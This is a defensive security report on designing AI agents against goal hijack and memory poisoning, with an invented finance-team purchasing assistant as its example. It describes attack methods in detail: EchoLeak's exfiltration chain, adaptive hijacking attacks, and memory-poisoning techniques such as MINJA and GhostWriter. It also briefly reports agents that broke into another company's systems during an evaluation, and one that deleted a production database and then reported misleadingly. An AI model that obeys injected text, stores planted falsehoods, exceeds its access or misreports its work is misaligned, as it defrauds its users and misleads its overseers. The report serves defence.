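# Securing AI agents at the design stage against goal hijack and memory poisoning

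## How an AI agent works and what is decided at the design stage

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as a search engine or a payment system, and uses the results to choose the next action. Much of the text an agent processes comes from people other than its owner, which exposes it to two kinds of attack. In goal hijack, an attacker makes the agent pursue an objective other than the one its user or operator authorised. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false or harmful content in the agent's memory, where it affects later behaviour. How much damage either attack can do depends heavily on what the designers decide before the agent is built: what it may read, do and keep in memory, and when it must stop and ask a person.

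### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, an OpenAI programming agent that runs on the user's computer. Other agents differ in detail but use the same basic loop.

The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt, the text sent to the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the machine, and finally the user's request, such as adding a diagram to a project's README file. Software converts this text into tokens (numbered fragments of words), and the model generates new tokens one at a time.

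That output is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In this example, the tool call is a command to print the README file. The harness, not the model, runs the command. It then appends the call and its result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message to the user.

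Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the harness sends the whole conversation, including earlier tool results, with every query. The context window is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output, and every model has a limit on its size. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust that limit. For security, it matters more that old text stays in the input. A web page fetched at the third step is still there at the thirtieth unless the harness has removed it.

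### Why instructions and data arrive as one stream

In Codex, each item in the initial prompt is labelled with a role. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single continuous stream of tokens, which tags divide into such roles. A tool tag is supposed to mark content from outside, which the model may use to inform its answer but must never follow as instructions.

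The tags are only more tokens, though. The model learns in training to give them weight, and no separate mechanism enforces them. Ye and colleagues argue that models do not reliably track the tags and instead infer who is speaking from how the text sounds. They cite earlier studies that moved instructions from one role to another and often found the output unchanged. They concede that this result alone is ambiguous, because a model might misidentify the role or identify it correctly and disregard the ranking, but in either case a designer cannot rely on the tags to enforce the ranking.

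In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's data separately so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token from the text so far. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

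Researchers have tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. An ordinary model gives a word the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, whether the word appears in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data so that instructions and data have different representations from the model's first layer onward. Its experiments show better separation even without dedicated safety training. This is promising, but it does not guarantee separation the way a parameterised query does.

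### What an agent remembers, and where

A stateless model retains nothing between calls except what training stored in its parameters, so another part of the system must save any other information and put it back into the prompt. There are several ways to do this, and they differ considerably in who writes the content and how long it lasts.

The current context is the agent's short-lived memory, which holds the instructions, messages and tool results of the current task. When it grows too long, many agents replace it with a session summary, a step called compaction. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, calls compaction "lossy by design" and explains that it flattens user messages, tool calls, tool results and earlier summaries into one text. A sentence from a stranger's email can then appear next to one from the user, with nothing to show which is which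 unless the developer has arranged for the summary to record it. Developers may also be unable to inspect the summary. The compaction service that Codex now uses, for example, returns an encrypted item that the developer cannot read.

An agent writes long-term notes to storage outside the context window and reads them back in later sessions. For example, a research agent that works out in one session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate can start the next session from that note instead of rediscovering the fact. The developer supplies the storage and so controls what goes in and how long it stays.

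Retrieved documents come from a collection that the agent searches, such as a product catalogue or a company's policies. In this method, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds the passages closest to the query and adds them to the prompt. Stored records of past tasks work in much the same way, but the agent's own activity produces them. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) distinguishes knowledge memory, which is reference material that someone loads in advance and updates slowly, from experience memory, which is a record of the agent's own interactions and their outcomes. Where poisoning is concerned, long-term memory covers the notes, summaries, preferences and task records that an agent can retrieve in later sessions.

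Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* that the boundary between RAG and agent memory has blurred, because document collections now also change as agents use them. For a designer, who can write to a store matters more than whether it is called RAG or memory.

The same survey has a compact way of stating how memory enters an agent's decisions. The action at step *t* is

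*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *Q*)

where *o*ₜ is what the agent observes (including the visible history of the task), *m*ₜ is what it retrieves from memory, *Q* is the task specification, and π is the policy, meaning the model together with its harness. *Q* normally stays fixed within a task. An attacker who cannot touch *Q* may still change the action through *o*ₜ or *m*ₜ, since all of these reach the model in one prompt.

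Hu and colleagues also split the life of a memory into three operations. Formation extracts candidate memories from recent events. Evolution merges them into the store, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless. Retrieval selects memories for the current step. Agents run these operations on very different schedules, and some retrieve only once, at the start of a task. Short-term and long-term memory can share one store and differ only in when the system writes to it and reads from it. An architecture diagram that shows memory as a single box therefore leaves most of the design undecided.

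### Injection, boundaries and borrowed authority

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the system as a user. For example, a customer might type a message that makes a shop's chatbot ignore the shop's refund rules. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives through a document, web page, email or tool result. In an example from David C, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV that leads a recruiter's screening system to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the system, as long as the system reads the CV.

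A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. A supplier's email crosses one when it enters the context window, for example. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey of attacks on agents, *SoK* (2026), treats two such crossings as critical. The first is where outside content enters the model's context, and designers should treat that content as hostile. The second is where the model's output reaches tools that act on the world. Here the survey classes the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything executes it. The survey also counts the model's weights and system prompt among the components on which the system's security rests. This is compatible with distrusting the output, because a designer can rely on nobody having tampered with the model and still not rely on what it produces.

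Within one agent, different tools can have their limits enforced by different components. Codex applies its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits file and network access, only to its own command-line tool. Bolin points out that tools a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task needs. A calendar assistant violates this principle if it can open everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. This example comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote in 2026 with sister agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies want permissions limited to exact resources, operations and timeframes, and they observe that organisations often grant them too broadly during design.

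A program becomes a confused deputy when someone with less authority induces it to misuse its own legitimate authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to update the system's billing file, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file. According to a set of lecture slides on the paper, the fault was that the compiler had two sources of authority, one from the user and one of its own, and the access check did not distinguish them.

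An agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, but it can be misled in far more ways. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments that no ordinary user could. In the audit log, these actions look like a trusted agent's normal activity, which delays detection. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that programmers could repair Hardy's compiler, but that with a language model they can only make confusion less likely and limit its consequences. That is a judgement about current models, and work like *ASIDE* may yet weaken it, but nothing available today justifies designing on the opposite assumption.

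### What belongs to the design phase

The design phase is the period in which people decide an agent's purpose, data sources, tools, permissions, memory and approval points, before they build and deploy it. The decisions are roughly these:

- what the agent is for, which events set it going, and which tasks are out of bounds
- which sources feed the context window, and who can write to each of them
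- which tools the agent has, and which operations each tool allows (looking up an order and changing one are separate grants)
- under whose identity the agent acts, on which resources and for how long
- what it stores, who can add to the store, whose sessions read from it, and when entries expire
- which actions wait for a person's approval, and who can interrupt a running task
- whether one agent does everything, or several with separate duties hand work to one another

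Development turns those decisions into working software and tests it. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, this work includes input validation, logging, vetting third-party components and red teaming (trial attacks by friendly testers). Deployment puts the agent into a real environment, preferably in stages, with narrow access at first. Operation covers monitoring, checking outputs and reviewing privileges for as long as the agent runs.

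Setting and enforcing a payment limit involves all four stages. Designers decide whether the agent may make payments and up to what amount. Developers write and test the check that rejects larger payments. At deployment, someone issues the credentials and may start with a single department. In operation, someone reviews the payment log and lowers the limit if needed.

The division is less tidy in practice, as the agencies' own document shows. Threat modelling is a structured account of what a system must protect, who could attack it, by which paths and what to do about each. The agencies place it under deployment in the main text and under development in the appendix, but in the design chapter they tell practitioners to understand threats and build in mitigations before development begins. Starting before development makes more sense, because a team that draws up its first threat model at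 deployment has already settled the agent's tools, data sources and memory.

### The example system: a purchasing assistant

The rest of this report uses an invented purchasing assistant as its example. It works for a twelve-person finance team that handles suppliers' orders and invoices. A language model in an ordinary agent loop chooses each step, and the harness gives it the following parts and permissions.

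| Part | Use | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox | Reads emails from suppliers | Read only |
| Order records | Looks up orders | Read only |
| Reply drafts | Drafts replies to suppliers | Create drafts; a member of the team sends them |
| Payment tool | Pays invoices | Up to 5,000 pounds per invoice unattended; above that, a member of the team must approve |
| Notes | Keeps long-term notes for later sessions | Read and write, in one store that all twelve members of the team share |

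## Agent goal hijack and how it differs from related failures

Anyone who can write to the purchasing assistant's supplier mailbox can send text to a model that also pays invoices. If that text makes the assistant pursue the sender's goals instead of the finance team's, the attack is an agent goal hijack. The term comes from a list of security risks published in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its guidance on web security.

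### OWASP's definition and where it came from

Goal hijack is ASI01, the first entry in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications that OWASP (2025) drew up with more than 100 experts. ASI stands for the group's Agentic Security Initiative. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a commentary by a member of the list's review board, quotes the definition as "attackers manipulating an agent's objectives, task selection, or decision pathways". Attackers can do this through prompts, deceptive tool outputs, malicious files, forged messages from other agents or poisoned external data. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, describes a hijacked agent as one that "gets steered toward someone else's objectives".

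The version that mentions "decision pathways" is broader, because the phrase could cover almost any influence on an agent's choices, including a supplier's lie about a delivery date. The simpler version is closer to the meaning used here, which depends on what the user or operator authorised.

An earlier guide from the same group, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), includes the category "intent breaking and goal manipulation" (T6). Sotiropoulos presents the Top 10 as built on the group's existing work, and T6 is the closest predecessor of ASI01. In T6, attackers exploit the lack of separation between data and instructions to alter an agent's planning, reasoning and self-evaluation. OWASP distinguishes this from ordinary prompt injection because the injected objective can shift the agent's reasoning over the long term.

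T6 covers some attacks that fit poorly under the new name. In its "reflection loop trap", an attacker traps the agent in endless self-analysis, so it uses up resources and never acts, but it isn't pursuing anyone else's objective. The older guide also mentions agent hijacking under both T6 and tool misuse, whereas the Top 10 gives goal hijack and tool misuse separate entries. The new name took time to settle. The press release from OWASP (2025) calls the first risk "Agent Behavior Hijacking", and Sotiropoulos's slides use both names. "Goal" is the better word because many things can change an agent's behaviour without changing its objective.

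### How a hijack proceeds

Suppose someone on the finance team asks the purchasing assistant to deal with the morning's supplier emails, and one is from an attacker. The harness fetches the attacker's email and appends it to the prompt.

The model then treats a passage in the email as an instruction. The harness may have labelled the email as outside content, but Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion gives reason to doubt that the label will prevent this.

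Next, the plan changes. The task specification, *Q*, is still the team member's request, but the model now produces a call to the payment tool instead of drafting a reply. In many agents, the plan is text that the model wrote at an earlier step. Once the model writes a new plan, the next prompt also includes that plan, which makes the diversion look like part of the task.

Finally, the harness carries out the call, and the assistant pays the 4,800 pounds with its own valid credentials. No permission check fails, because the assistant has permission to pay invoices below the approval limit. Sotiropoulos makes the same point about harmful sequences of tool calls that stay within policy throughout.

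Ordinary program code receives the email and executes the payment, so a designer can put firm limits on both steps. The misreading and the change of plan happen inside the model, where a designer can make them less likely but cannot rule them out.

### EchoLeak

The best-known case in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's work emails and files. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found it in 2025. According to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, it was alarming because the attacker had to send only one crafted email and the victim did not have to click on anything.

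The email stayed in the victim's mailbox until the victim asked Copilot a question. Copilot's search component retrieved the email as possibly relevant context, and the model followed the instructions hidden in it. Copilot then placed internal data in the web address of an image. When the victim's browser loaded the image, it sent the data outside the organization. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions and restricted outgoing links, but the attack got past both defenses.

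Sotiropoulos uses a simplified variant to illustrate ASI01. In it, a user asks for a summary of an email thread, but a message in the thread redirects the agent to compile earlier emails and attachments and send them outside the organisation. He notes that Copilot leaked the data using the victim's permissions, which makes it a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

In the original attack, the data left through the display of an image, a channel that a designer listing Copilot's tools could easily have omitted. The attack could also succeed while Copilot answered the victim's question. A hijack can add an objective without replacing the authorised one, so a user who gets a good answer has no reason to suspect anything.

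According to Fidelis Security, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Cycode says that OWASP built its list from real incidents and gives EchoLeak as an example, but EchoLeak qualifies only if a researchers' demonstration counts as an incident. It is good evidence that the whole chain can work against a widely used product with defences switched on, but it doesn't show how often attackers succeed.

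### The January 2025 hijacking evaluation

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a test of how easily attackers could hijack an agent. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that summer, MeriTalk reported, and the publication now carries the new name.

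The staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings (office work, travel, Slack messaging and banking) and gives the agent tools for each. In every scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent then encounters data containing an attack meant to make it carry out a second, malicious task. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

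The staff corrected bugs in the existing scenarios and added three kinds of malicious task: downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending the user's data in bulk to a stranger, and emailing personalised phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. They often got the agent to do each of these.

They then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against this particular model. The team developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on held-out ones. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim under stated test conditions, was 11% for the strongest existing attack and 81% for the strongest new one. Although developed only on office tasks, the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

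Both tests used the same model, and only the attacks changed. The 11% was a fair measure of resistance to known attacks, but a designer who took it as the risk from an attacker who could experiment on the model would have been badly mistaken.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when the team made 25 attempts at each attack. If every attempt had been an independent draw with a 57% chance, the chance of at least one success in 25 would have been

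1 − (1 − 0.57)²⁵ ≈ 0.9999999993

which is as good as certain. The measured 80% is much lower, so the odds must have varied greatly from one scenario to another, with some attacks failing almost every time however often the team repeated them. The breakdown by task also shows large differences: the malicious script ran often, while the theft of large files seldom succeeded. CAISI warns against dismissing the rarer outcome, because losing a large amount of data costs far more than sending a stranger a harmless email.

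These results come from simulated tests of one model that is now two years old, so the percentages are not reliable estimates of current rates. The method remains more useful, because a test that adapts its attacks to the model, holds back some tasks and repeats its attempts comes closer to what a real attacker would do.

### Prompt injection, tool misuse and misalignment

CAISI calls agent hijacking a type of indirect prompt injection, and its follow-up a year later treated the two terms as synonyms. Separating them is more useful, because prompt injection is a means and goal hijack is a result. An injected sentence that makes the purchasing assistant draft its replies in verse is a nuisance, but it doesn't hijack the assistant's goal, because the assistant is still answering suppliers. Conversely, in one of OWASP's T6 scenarios, an attacker manipulates how an agent learns from experience,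 which can redirect the agent without an explicit command in any prompt.

Snyk's *Agent goal hijack* instead distinguishes prompt injection, which alters a single output, from goal hijack, which redirects behaviour over several steps. This works as a rule of thumb, but a single output can be all an attacker needs if it sends a payment to a criminal.

Tool misuse has its own entry in the Top 10, ASI02. Resilient Cyber quotes a definition in which the agent stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. Goal hijack usually leads to tool misuse, because agents act on the world through tools, but either can happen alone. An agent with a vaguely described clean-up tool may delete valid records because it misjudged which ones were old, with no attacker involved. A hijacked purchasing assistant could tell a member of the team that a fraudulent invoice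 has passed every check, and that person would then make the payment. A designer who monitors only tool calls would miss this attack because the agent makes none.

Misalignment means that an agent pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, though no attacker has redirected it. During a security evaluation in July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

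OWASP's categories are less clear about whether there has to be an attacker. The threat table in OWASP's guide lists misaligned behaviour as arising "without direct malicious input", but the longer description of the same threat includes attackers who exploit prompt injection. The Top 10's last entry, rogue agents, covers both compromised agents and those that drift by themselves. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database and then produced misleading reports about it. OWASP's guide files this case under supply chain attacks, while Sotiropoulos puts it under rogue agents. Neither account mentions an attacker, so it was not a goal hijack.

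The distinction affects what a designer can expect from a control. Screening incoming email may stop some attackers, but it does nothing about an agent that goes wrong without being attacked. A limit on payments restricts the damage in both cases.

### Hard cases

Whether an event counts as goal hijack depends on what the user or operator authorised, and some cases are harder to classify than the definition suggests.

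A supplier might email a purchasing assistant to say that an order arrived on Monday when it never left the warehouse. The email contains no instruction, but the assistant accepts the claim and pays the invoice. This is fraud, but the assistant was still pursuing its authorised objective, paying for delivered goods, on the basis of a false fact. OWASP's broad wording about decision pathways and poisoned data could cover this case, but its own guide classifies comparable cases separately. For example, it lists false exchange rates that lead agents into bad trades under cascading hallucination. The separation is sensible because even a model that never obeyed a stranger's instruction would still act on the false claim. The remedy is to check the claim against a source that the supplier does not control.

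Attacks that change a single parameter are harder to classify. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker uses indirect prompt injection to make a business assistant replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's own, and the user, trusting the assistant, sends the money. OWASP lists this under manipulation of humans. If a purchasing assistant made the payment itself, the attack could be considered a goal hijack, although the assistant's goal of paying an invoice arguably had not changed. The team authorised a payment to a particular supplier, and paying somebody else is a different objective.

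The attacker could achieve the same thing by simply stating that the supplier's account number has changed, which looks like another false fact with no instruction. Whether this is a hijack is therefore better judged by who has authority over the value than by the wording. The team expects suppliers to report deliveries, so a false report is a lie from a source the assistant was meant to consult. But if the team has decided that account numbers may come only from its own verified records, an attacker who changes one by email has taken over a decision reserved for the team, and that is a hijack however the email is worded. If the team never decided where account numbers may come from, there is no clear answer, which is a good reason to decide during design.

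Genuine requests can look exactly like attacks. A supplier who sent the wrong invoice might write, "Disregard yesterday's invoice and pay the attached one today." This text comes from outside, is phrased as a command, and would change the assistant's next action, but it is not a hijack, because there is no attacker and handling corrected invoices is part of the assistant's job. A filter that blocked every such message would stop the assistant from doing that job. The assistant should treat the message as a request, compare the new invoice with the order, and pay only if the team's rules allow it. It does not need to work out whether the sender is honest, because the steps are the same either way.

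Sometimes the harmful instruction comes from an authorised user. For example, a member of the finance team might add a personal bill of 400 pounds to a routine request to pay invoices. The user authorised the payment, but the company, as operator, did not. If the employee could have made the same payment by hand, this is ordinary insider fraud carried out with a new tool, and calling it a hijack adds little. If the employee has no payment rights, they have used the agent to exceed their authority, and it has pursued their objective instead of the company's. This is goal hijack by direct prompt injection. OWASP describes a similar case, in which someone tells a chatbot to ignore its original instructions and use its tools for unauthorised actions. The designer therefore has to record what each user may authorise, because permission to use the agent does not necessarily include permission to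 authorise everything it can do.

Slow drift is the hardest case to detect. In what OWASP calls gradual plan injection, an attacker introduces small sub-goals one at a time, and the agent moves away from its original objective while its reasoning still looks logical. An attacker might ask the purchasing assistant to confirm an order number, then to list related orders, then to include their prices "for reconciliation", until the draft reply contains a competitor's terms. This becomes a hijack once the assistant is working towards something the team did not authorise, even if nobody can name the exact step at which that happened. Because each step is only a small extension of the last, a check that compares each action with the previous one will probably miss the drift. The check has to compare each action with the original request, which the harness must keep intact when it summarises a long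 task. If the drift carries over between sessions through the assistant's stored notes, it is also memory poisoning. Without an attacker, the same drift would be misalignment or plain error.

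## Memory poisoning and how it differs from an attack in one session

As an example of memory poisoning, suppose the purchasing assistant receives an email on Monday claiming that a supplier has changed its bank account. The assistant pays nobody that day, but it saves the new account number in the finance team's shared notes. On Thursday a different member of the team asks it to pay that supplier, and the assistant retrieves the note and sends the money to the attacker.

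OWASP's Top 10 lists the threat as ASI06, memory and context poisoning. That title is broader than the definition used here, because an agent's context also includes text it sees only during the current task, while memory poisoning requires content that outlasts the session in which it arrived. An attack can be both memory poisoning and goal hijack, since the first term describes how an attack persists and the second describes what it achieves. The false account number is both if the team has decided that account numbers may come only from its own verified records.

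### Similar attacks and honest mistakes

In training-data poisoning, an attacker alters the examples used to train a model, and the damage ends up in the model's parameters. Memory poisoning doesn't change the parameters. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, point out that memory records act only while the agent is running, as examples in its prompt. A team that finds a poisoned record can delete it, whereas a developer may have to retrain a poisoned model. But switching to a new model doesn't remove a poisoned record, because the new model will receive the same records.

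An ordinary prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the context window. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that memory poisoning needs just one successful write. After that, the attacker no longer needs to be involved, and the victim may be someone who never saw the original email. The evidence is also split between sessions. For example, Monday's log might show an assistant saving a routine update, and Thursday's might show it relying on the team's own notes to pay a known supplier.

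An attack written for one session often makes a poor memory attack. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested an injection from AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI used, on agents with long-term memory. The agents stored it about as often as they stored attacks designed for memory, but it affected their later behaviour in at most 16.7% of cases because they seldom retrieved it. AgentDojo scores only what happens within a session, so it would record a memory attack like Monday's email as a failure.

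An outdated note can cause the same loss without an attack. If a supplier changes banks and the old account number stays in the assistant's memory, the payment goes to the wrong place. The assistant can't avoid the problem by refusing updates, because deadlines and contact details do change. Attackers can take advantage of this by presenting false information as a routine update. Checking the account number against a current record helps with both outdated and false notes, while checking who wrote the note helps only with the attack.

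### Poisoned document collections

An attacker can also poison the documents that an agent searches. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang, Chen et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which a few specially written documents took control of a model's answers. This attack works even if the agent saves nothing, because the document does harm whenever a search returns it. Giving the purchasing assistant read-only access to order records would not prevent such an attack if suppliers could type comments into those records.

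Malicious instructions can move from a document collection into an agent's notes. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, put two malicious documents into a collection that agents searched. One looked like a company compliance memo and contained a rule that all outgoing email be copied to an outside address. In the first session, the user asked the agent to find compliance rules and save them. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked the agent to draft a project status email. Leong wiped the conversation history between sessions, so an agent that followed the memo in the fourth session had to get the rule from its notes or from the documents.

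When Leong took away the tool for recalling notes, several models searched the document collection again and reconstructed the rule from it. A team that deletes a poisoned note therefore also has to find and remove the document it came from.

### How content gets into long-term memory

Dash and colleagues identify four ways in which agents write to long-term memory. The examples in the table apply them to the purchasing assistant.

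| Way in | What starts the write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Some text tells the agent to save something | An email asks the assistant to record a new account number |
| Saving policy | The system prompt tells the agent to keep useful information | The assistant decides that a supplier's new payment terms are worth keeping |
| Compaction | The context grows too long, or the session ends | A claim that appears in several emails survives into the summary |
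| Saved procedure | The agent finishes a task and stores the method for reuse | The assistant saves a payment routine that includes a step an attacker introduced |

When an attacker uses an explicit instruction, the attacker specifies what the agent stores. In the other cases, the model selects what to store, so the attacker only has to supply something that looks worth keeping.

Dash and colleagues describe attacks that follow from this. An attacker can tell the agent to save something immediately, or only after the user gives an everyday reply such as "yes". Repeating a claim makes it more likely to survive compaction. An attacker can also invent a fact or an account of a successful past task to satisfy the agent's policy on what to save, or insert a harmful step into a saved procedure. The harm from an inserted step may grow over time, because some agents revise their own procedures and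 treat every run without an error as proof that the steps are right.

Invented facts and task records are hard to catch because they contain no command. Torres and colleagues used a GPT model to check their attack emails for prompt injection, and it flagged 85% of the emails that contained commands but only 6% of those that politely stated false facts.

Dash and colleagues trace these attacks to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which does not reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of where text came from. A designer who cannot change the model can still address the other seven. Two of these are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and do not tell the model to keep sources apart when it summarises. The other five are in the surrounding system. For example, nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the write, and an outsider can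 trigger compaction by sending enough text.

### Three stages of an attack

A poisoned entry does harm only if the agent stores it, later retrieves it, and then acts on it. For one planted entry and one later task,

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

where the vertical bar means "given that". This is the ordinary rule for the probability that several events all happen, so it holds whatever the agent's design. Its use is in showing where a control takes effect.

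Invented figures can illustrate the example of the false account number. The assistant saves the number with probability 0.5. When someone later asks for a payment to that supplier, the assistant retrieves the note with probability 0.6 and, if it does, pays the false account with probability 0.4. The chance that a given payment goes to the false account is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%.

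Suppose the team adds one control that cuts one of these probabilities to a fifth of its value. The last column gives the chance of at least one wrong payment in ten.

| Control (all figures invented) | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on | One payment | Ten payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 12% | 47% |
| Write check on new notes | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4% | 9% |
| Retrieval only from approved sources | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 2.4% | 19% |
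| A person checks the account number | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.4% | 19% |

All three controls are equally good for a single payment, but over ten payments the write check does about twice as well. If it works, there is no false note to retrieve. The other two leave the note in place, so they have to work again at every payment. For *n* payments the formula becomes

P(at least one wrong payment) = P(stored) × [1 − (1 − *ra*)ⁿ]

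where *r* is the probability of retrieval and *a* the probability of action.

This calculation treats the payments as independent, which they may not be, and covers only one email from the attacker. An attacker who can keep sending emails has repeated chances to get past the write check. If the payment tool accepted only account numbers from the verified records, the last probability would be zero for this attack, so the attack would fail regardless of the other two.

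### What published success rates count

Published success rates for memory attacks range from zero to 100%, partly because researchers use "attack success rate" for different stages of an attack.

| Study | Name of the rate | What it counts | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Attack success | Later questions about the victim that lead to the attacker's false reasoning | All three |
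| Dash and colleagues | Attack success | Tests that leave the planted instruction in memory | Storage |
| Dash and colleagues | Retrieval success | Stored instructions that affect a later session | Retrieval and action |
| Torres and colleagues | Activation | Later requests in which the agent follows the planted entry | Action, possibly with retrieval |
| Wang and colleagues | Attack success | Later questions containing the attacker's trigger phrase that get the planted answer | All three |
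| Leong | Attack success | Runs in which the agent emails the attacker's address | All three, with retrieval almost guaranteed |

Torres and colleagues measure the "activation rate after retrieval" but do not make clear whether they divide by all trials or only by those in which the agent retrieved the entry. If they divide by all trials, multiplying this rate by their retrieval rate would count retrieval twice.

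### Whether the agent stores it

In Dong and colleagues' attack, called MINJA, the attacker only needs to ask a shared agent questions and see its answers, as any ordinary user can. The agents in their tests saved past questions with their reasoning, and later used similar records as worked examples. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to reason, wrongly, that one patient's data is now under another patient's number, and the agent itself stores this reasoning. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent may follow the stored example and look up the second patient's data instead.

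The researchers tested an agent for hospital records, one for online shopping and one for multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each combination of agent, model and dataset, they used nine pairs of a victim and a target, such as two patients or two products. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions and 76.8% of later questions about the victim produced the false reasoning.

The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o. It exceeds 70% in only three of the six combinations in the current version of the results, although people often quote MINJA as succeeding more than 70% of the time on most datasets. Performance on unrelated questions fell by less than 2% on three of the four datasets, so general quality monitoring would probably have missed the attack.

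The MINJA attack requires a memory that users share, like the finance team's. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account, which is much harder than asking questions.

In Torres and colleagues' attack, GhostWriter, the attacker sends an email or a calendar invitation to someone whose assistant processes incoming messages automatically, and never needs to use the agent. The team tested five memory designs on each of four models. They filled every memory with a simulated week of office work, then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each. On average, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time. The exceptions were Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform content before saving it and sometimes lost the planted content in the process.

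Rewriting had a much larger effect on MINJA. Wang and colleagues gave a personal assistant 2,000 legitimate memories and compared a plain store, which keeps text as it arrives, with Mem0, which extracts facts and rewrites them. MINJA's poison entered the plain store every time, came first in the search results for 45% of test questions, and succeeded on 45%. With Mem0, it entered the store 17% of the time, came first for 14% of questions, and succeeded on 3%. Most failures happened at retrieval with the plain store and at storage with Mem0.

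The contrast with GhostWriter is probably due to the type of content. MINJA depends on a chain of reasoning, which Mem0 tends to break up or discard. A false email address is a short fact, the kind of thing such a system is meant to keep.

Rewriting is not a dependable defence, though. Wang and colleagues designed their own attack, MemPoison, to survive it, and reached 95% on the same assistant with Mem0. In CAISI's hijacking test, new attacks also did far better than known ones. Unlike GhostWriter, MemPoison works only when a particular trigger phrase appears in a later query. Wang and colleagues also criticise MemoryGraft, an earlier attack that poisons an agent's records of past experience, for assuming that agents store everything they receive.

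The choice of model matters at this stage too. Leong tested 29 commercial model versions, most of them ten times. GPT-5.1 saved the attacker's address in all ten runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 saved nothing in its ten. Gemini 3.7 Flash used its save tool in six runs but never stored the address. A test that only counted uses of the save tool would have scored those six runs as successful attacks.

### Whether the agent retrieves it

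The effect of a poisoned entry depends on what else is in memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MINJA attack on a hospital-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six correct records already in it, four of them general health queries and two about the victim. The study used 50 versions of the attack.

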